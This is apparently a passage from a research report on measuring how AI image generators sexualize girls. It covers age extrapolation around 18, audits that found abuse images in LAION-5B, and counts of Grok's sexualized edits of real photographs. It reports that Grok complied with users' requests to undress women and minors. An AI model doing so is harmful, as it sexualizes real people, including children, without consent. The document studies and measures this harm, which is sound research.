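In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, the classifier flagged 73% of VQGAN-CLIP's pictures of girls at 17 and 47% at 18. This seems to be the only published measurement that covers both minors and adults with the same generator, wording and classifier. A tester who measured only adults and assumed the rate at 17 was the same as at 18 would have underestimated it by 26 percentage points.

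The odds at 17 were about three times those at 18, a difference of 1.11 in log-odds with a standard error of about 0.30. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, even allowing for 17 having had the highest rate of the ages tested. A steep trend with age is also implausible, because if the log-odds kept falling by 1.11 a year, the rate would drop to 1% by age 22.

The fall may still reflect the classifier's errors rather than the pictures. Based on the two raters' figures for 18, researchers who studied only adults and used human judges would have predicted a rate of 75% to 88% for 17, and the classifier's 73% does not contradict that. Researchers who extrapolate from adults should use the same measure on both sides of 18 and treat a mismatch as evidence about the measure as well as the generator.

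For Stable Diffusion, by contrast, the flagged rate for girls peaked at 42% both at 18 and at one younger age, with no trend in between. Using the rate at 18 to estimate the rates at younger ages would have given the correct figure at that one age and a figure that was correct or too high at the others. The same extrapolation would therefore have been too low for the other generator and, if anything, too high for Stable Diffusion.

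The assumption about the gap was better supported. Both generators produced many more flagged pictures of girls than of boys at every age from 12 to 18. For VQGAN-CLIP at 18, the rates were 47% for females and 3% for males, an odds ratio of about 29. At 17, the rate for boys was no higher than 9%, so the odds ratio was at least 27. The odds ratio at 18 could easily be half or double the estimate because it is based on only three flagged pictures of males, but the direction of the gap is not in doubt. Still, two generators from 2022 with little protection for prompts that mentioned children are a narrow basis for a general rule.

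Wolfe and colleagues measured only one adult age, so their data can't test a fitted trend. Testing one would require rates from the same generator at several adult ages and several younger ages, and only someone legally authorized could make the images for the younger ages.

### Why behavior may change at 18

An unfiltered network would probably not treat 17- and 18-year-olds very differently, because they look much the same and few captions on the web give an exact age. This argument is much weaker for an eight-year-old, who looks very different from an adult and appears in different kinds of photographs.

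The inference is weaker still for a finished product, because a prompt filter can treat "17" and "18" as entirely different even though the people pictured would look alike. If the network would sexualize 46% of its pictures of 14-year-old girls and filters stop 99% of those, fewer than one request in 200 would give the user a sexualized picture. An extrapolation that is correct for the network might therefore be wrong for the product by a factor of 100. Some products refuse most requests for children outright, as Google's Imagen did when Castleman and Korolova tried it, which leaves hardly any rate to estimate.

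Developers also change the training data, and the effect depends on what they remove. Removing sexual pictures of adults should lower the rate at all ages, though perhaps not by much. Freepik trained F-Lite on about 80 million pictures labelled safe for work, yet *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* found no significant difference between the sexual ratings of F-Lite's pictures and those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The researchers point out that nobody outside the company knows how good the safety labels were.

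Removing pictures of children from the training data could raise or lower the rate for children. A generator trained on fewer such pictures may be less able to draw a child at all, sexualized or not. But a generator also learns what normally appears with a child from ordinary photographs of classrooms and birthday parties, and without them it may borrow more from pictures of adult women. When Creţu and colleagues filtered children out of training data, the children in the resulting pictures looked about 15 on average, so a request for a much younger child could produce something closer to the adult pattern.

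Such removal is unlikely to produce a sharp cutoff at 18, because the software that does it judges age by appearance and will keep some 16-year-olds and discard some 20-year-olds. Safeguards that screen finished pictures by apparent age would have the same problem. The youngest adults may therefore receive some of the protection meant for children, and their rates may dip. A trend fitted through that dip could predict lower rates below 18 for reasons unrelated to how the network depicts women of different ages. Refitting the trend without ages 18 to 21 would show how much it depends on them.

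The words for age can also cause a jump. If 16 and 17 have sexual connotations in CLIP, as Wolfe and colleagues suspected, the rate would be higher just below 18. The number 18 may have sexual connotations too, since pornographic sites have reason to advertise that performers are of legal age. In that case, a study of adults that started at 18 would have an inflated first figure. Researchers also tend to write "woman" for adults and "girl" for children. If they change the noun at 18, they can't separate its effect from the effect of age.

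A text-only association test could look for this kind of jump. It would compare neutral phrases for ages 17 and 18 that use the same noun, then compare the two nouns at the same adult age. A sharp difference would be a reason not to extrapolate from adults, but finding none would not rule out a jump later in the generator.

Newer training methods may weaken these verbal associations. According to *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, the developers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 filtered the training data with NSFW classifiers and added captions written by an image-captioning model. These captions may omit the sexual slang that accompanied the pictures on the web, but they may also replace stated ages with guesses. A model that calls every young woman a "girl" would further blur the line between adults and children. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger because the developers have not published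 the training data.

The break can also come from judges who apply a stricter standard to pictures of children than of adults. The rate would then jump at 18 even if the generator drew everyone the same way. To extend a trend across that age, researchers need to record features whose meaning doesn't depend on age, such as visible nudity, a particular pose or a crop that removes the face. They can then apply the stricter standard for children to the predicted features. This makes the measurement more consistent but adds another step that could go wrong.

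### What bounds remain without continuity

With no assumption about the break, adult pictures leave the rate for girls anywhere between 0% and 100%. Researchers can narrow the range by stating the largest jump they consider plausible. If the odds just below 18 may be up to k times higher or lower than the trend predicts, the limits are

lowest rate = o / (k + o), highest rate = ko / (1 + ko)

where o is the predicted odds. In the earlier example, the trend predicted 46% at 14, so o is 0.87.

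| Largest change in the odds (k) | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (continuity) | 46% | 46% |
| 3 | 22% | 72% |
| 10 | 8% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 99% |

For VQGAN-CLIP, the change between ages 17 and 18 was about a factor of three, at least by the classifier's labels. Allowing for a jump of that size makes the range 50 percentage points wide, before adding sampling error or doubts about the slope. For a product with strong filters, the jump could easily be a factor of 100, which would make the range almost useless.

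Knowing how the safeguards work could rule out rates above the adult trend. The developer would have to show that its protections for minors only remove sexual content, and that the underlying network's rate doesn't jump above the trend for minors. In the example, the rate for 14-year-old girls would then be at most 46%. It is easy to believe that a filter only removes content. But VQGAN-CLIP puts the assumption about the network in doubt, and an outsider who sees only the finished product can't verify it.

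Developers are in a better position, because they can see how often each filter intervenes. Suppose a company knows that its prompt filter stops 98% of requests for pictures of children. Then at most 2% of those requests can produce a sexualized picture, whatever the network would otherwise do. This limit doesn't depend on continuity or any data about adults. But it applies to all requests taken together, and the rate among those that get through could still be high.

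The direction of the gap between girls and boys is easier to defend than the rate for either. If the odds for women are 7.7 times those for men, the gap reverses below 18 only if the jump lowers the odds for girls relative to boys by more than a factor of 7.7. A filter that checked pictures of girls much more strictly than pictures of boys could do that. If adults show no gap, as the results for neutral prompts in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* suggest for two generators, even a small difference between the two jumps would create one among children, and we could not predict its direction from the adult data.

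## Evidence from images that already exist

Prompts that ask for adults still produce some pictures of people who look under 18. Researchers can avoid generating anything by studying pictures that already exist, either in a generator's training data or among those its users have published. Downloading an illegal picture can still be a crime, so auditors usually leave the most serious material to authorized bodies.

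### Audits of training data

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched LAION-5B, an open dataset. Developers had used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. LAION (2023), the nonprofit that published the dataset, says it has more than 5.85 billion entries and contains links to images, not the images themselves.

Thiel, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, started with links that LAION's safety classifier had flagged, according to 404 Media. He sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that recognizes known abuse images using perceptual hashes, which barely change when someone resizes a picture. He also used cryptographic hashes, which match only exact copies. To look for uncatalogued pictures, he added classifiers and a nearest-neighbor search, which lists the entries whose embeddings are closest to a given picture's.

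The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) then confirmed the matches where it could. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view the material themselves and reported it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that, in one stage of the audit, PhotoDNA matched 27 links in the first segment of LAION-2B-multi, which has captions in languages other than English, and a nearest-neighbor search returned 2,773 results. 404 Media reported that the whole audit found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside bodies validated 1,008. Gupta (2024), in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*, puts the number at 1,679. Thiel revised the audit report several times in its first week,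 which may explain the difference.

None of these figures is a total, because Thiel examined only a subset of the collection, as SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) points out, and nobody can hash a picture whose link has died. Dividing 3,226 by 5.85 billion gives about one entry in 1.8 million, but this isn't the rate for the whole collection, because Thiel sampled where such material was most likely to be, as he told Tech Policy Press. LAION later compared the collection with lists from C3P and other hotlines and released a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed, including Thiel's 1,008, according to 404 Media. The first audit therefore probably missed a good deal.

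Software that screens images, like image generators, can be trained on data that contains abuse images. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported abuse images in NudeNet, a collection that developers use to train nudity detectors. The collection had been available for download since June 2019.

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, reported the audit of LAION-400M that Wolfe and colleagues cite. They found pornography, depictions of rape, and racist and ethnic slurs. Even search terms with no sexual meaning and only a loose connection to women returned pornographic pictures. This finding is closer to sexualization bias than a count of illegal files is, because it concerns the pictures that accompany ordinary words. But the search tool ranked pictures by their CLIP similarity to the term, so its results depend on the encoder as well as the collection.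 The top results also don't show what proportion of the relevant pictures are pornographic, since a page could be full of pornography whether that proportion was half or one in 10,000.

### Why training data can't give the rate

Before Thiel's audit, researchers thought generators made abuse images by combining adult pornography with innocent photographs of children, according to Fortune (2023). Thiel concludes that illegal images in the training data probably add to this ability, but not necessarily by much. Deleting every illegal image might therefore leave the rate of sexualized output from neutral prompts almost unchanged.

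Finding such a picture in LAION-5B does not prove that a particular generator learned from it. The first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on the English-language part, so their training data may not have included the 27 matches in LAION-2B-multi. But a picture that appears many times can influence a model more than its share of the data suggests, because models sometimes memorize repeated images.

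A bigger problem is that these audits count illegal images, but a generator may sexualize children by default mostly because of lawful ones, such as pornography that calls adult performers "girls". A search for CSAM would correctly exclude those images.

An audit for bias would select captions that mention a girl and nothing sexual, then compare the share of their pictures that a classifier flags with the share for similar captions about boys. LAION published safety scores along with its links, so a researcher could attempt this without opening a picture, though the classifier's errors would affect the result. The result would resemble p(girl, a), but for the training data. The generator's rate could still differ, for instance because of filtering or later training. Outsiders also can't audit a private collection.

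### Three samples of Grok's pictures

Published outputs at least show what a working generator has produced. The largest studies concern Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Users could ask Grok's account on X to alter a photograph, and it posted the result publicly. In late December 2025, X introduced one-click editing, and users began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs. In a New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok made more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine.

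Two nonprofits also analyzed Grok's images. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports the results from AI Forensics, a European group, and *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) reports those from the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The second report's main text doesn't name the classifier, but Red Hot Cyber identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini.

| | Bouchaud | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues |
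|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of pictures | 25 December to 1 January | 29 December to 8 January | 1 to 7 January |
| Pictures analyzed | About 20,000 | 20,000 | 525,000 |
| Selection | No content filter; not exhaustive | Random sample of 4.6 million | Pictures posted by Grok |
| What counted | Minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | Underwear, swimwear, sexual positions or sexual fluids | Sexual images of women |
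| Classifier | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4.1-mini | One model to find women, another to judge sexual content |
| Human check | 100 pictures, plus those of apparent minors | Pictures of apparent minors | A selection |
| Share counted | 53% | 65% | At least 41% |

The difference between 41% and 65% depends partly on which people are counted. According to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, the center estimated that there were almost two million sexualized pictures of women. That would be about 43% of the total, close to the Times's figure. The center's definition is also broad enough to include an ordinary photograph of someone in a swimsuit.

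Because the center drew a random sample, the sampling error for the 65% can be calculated, and it is less than one percentage point either way. The classifier's errors could matter more. The center reports an F1 score of 95%, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of sexualized pictures that the classifier finds. If the classifier found every sexualized picture, that score would mean 9.5% of its flags were wrong and the true share was 59%. If it made no false flags, the same score would mean it missed 9.5% of sexualized pictures and the true share was 72%.

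Bouchaud's sampling error is harder to estimate. About 8,500 users requested the 20,000 pictures, and one user's requests are likely to resemble one another, so the sample contains less information than 20,000 independent requests would.

### Counting apparent minors

The center found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample, or 0.5%, and scaled this up to an estimated total of 23,338. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The center used AI to pick out candidate images, and reviewers then checked that each person shown was "clearly under the age of 18". This check removes false alarms, but it can't recover children the software missed, and it excludes teenagers who could pass for adults. The center's steps to avoid viewing CSAM may also have kept the most serious images out of the count. The estimate covers only photorealistic images, and Red Hot Cyber reports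 a separate estimate of about 9,900 cartoon images of children.

In Bouchaud's study, Gemini judged that 2% of the pictures, about 400, showed someone aged 18 or younger. This is not the share of sexualized minors, because it includes 18-year-olds, and a later AI Forensics policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), notes that the people shown were not necessarily in minimal attire. Bouchaud examined these pictures by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, 0.15% of the sample.

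The center's rate is more than three times as high, and chance can't explain the difference. Bouchaud's data end on 1 January, before most of the surge. His figure of 30 also leaves out boys and any minor whom Gemini classified as an adult.

Bouchaud did not publish the pictures. AI Forensics later analyzed 2,000 conversations with Grok, found images of people it suspected were minors, and reported the images to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organization that handles reports of CSAM.

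### What the companies said

X and xAI did not respond to the Times's questions. X had said earlier in January that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. Around 8 January, it limited the Grok account's image generation to paying users, and about a week later it said the account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing.

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes an admission of "lapses in safeguards" posted by the Grok account. The account belongs to a chatbot, so the post is weak evidence of what the company knew. According to The Independent, Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". The two nonprofits' counts could be right even if no such images existed, because both include children in bikinis.

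Musk also said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Whether or not that assigns responsibility fairly, researchers have to separate users' requests from the model's behavior before they can use these counts to measure bias.

### User requests and default behavior

Many users asked for sexualized pictures. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* reports that more than half of the requests it collected used recurring phrases for undressing people. At least a quarter of the 50,000 posts mentioning Grok in Bouchaud's sample asked for an image, and words about removing or changing clothes were prominent in those requests. In most of his examples with minors, teenagers had asked for harmless changes to their own photographs, and other users then replied with sexual or demeaning requests. Grok complied in every case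 he describes.

The share of published pictures that are sexualized is

s = qh + (1 − q)d

where q is the share that came from sexual requests, h is the share of those that turned out sexualized, and d is the rate among all other pictures. Only s is known. If s is 53% and h is 95%, then d is 11% if half the pictures came from sexual requests, but less than 2% if 55% did. A small error in q would change the conclusion about the generator's default behavior completely.

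Comparisons between the sexes have the same problem. Bouchaud reports that women were 81% of the people in minimal attire, but they were also 74% of all the people depicted. If each picture shows one person, about 60% of the women and 40% of the others were in minimal attire. This gap is smaller than the 81% alone implies, and it could come entirely from what users requested.

Changes over time are just as ambiguous. AI Forensics reports that the share of pictures showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. New safeguards may have caused the fall, as the group suggests. X had also restricted the feature to paying users, who had previously made only 22% of the pictures, and some people may have stopped asking for such pictures.

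Editing a photograph is also a different task from drawing a girl from a neutral prompt. The original photograph determines much of the result and may already be sexualized. The center did not collect originals or prompts, so it could not separate edited photographs from pictures that Grok made from text alone.

These studies are good evidence of harm from actual use, and of what Grok would do when asked. Later evidence is similar. *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a C3P finding, published in September, that Grok had enabled users to generate CSAM. The Internet Watch Foundation found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The increase could reflect more offenders, more capable generators or more effective searching, and it doesn't show how any generator responds to a neutral prompt.

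### What prompt logs would add

A log that linked each request to its source photograph and result would let a researcher select the neutral requests for pictures of girls and estimate

d(girl) = sexualized pictures / all neutral requests for girls

Comparing this rate with the same rate for boys would measure the bias. The log would have to include refusals and blocked pictures. It should also include repeated attempts, because a user may publish only one picture out of ten tries. Edits and pictures made from text would need separate rates.

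Neutral requests for pictures of girls may be rare, but if only one in 1,000 of the 4.6 million pictures came from such a request, the log would still contain 4,600 of them. If the true rate of sexualization among those were 10%, the margin of error would be less than one percentage point. Nobody would have to generate new pictures. Because the existing ones might include illegal images, the company or an authorized body would have to score them and release only the counts.

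Someone would still have to decide which requests were neutral. A sentence that looks innocent may continue an earlier sexual conversation or contain slang that only some users recognize. Two people could independently label a sample of requests without seeing the resulting images, which would show how often they disagree and keep a shocking image from influencing their judgment. Logs also contain private conversations and photographs, and the people in the photographs may never have agreed to any use of them.

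Outsiders could attempt a limited version with requests on X, where the request and the result were often public. This would miss private requests in Grok's app or on its website, and posts that X or users had already deleted. Access is another obstacle. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh, who heads technical research at AlgorithmWatch, says X blocked the group's research into AI-generated sexual images. The European Commission has ordered X to keep its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, so regulators may be able to examine records that researchers can't.
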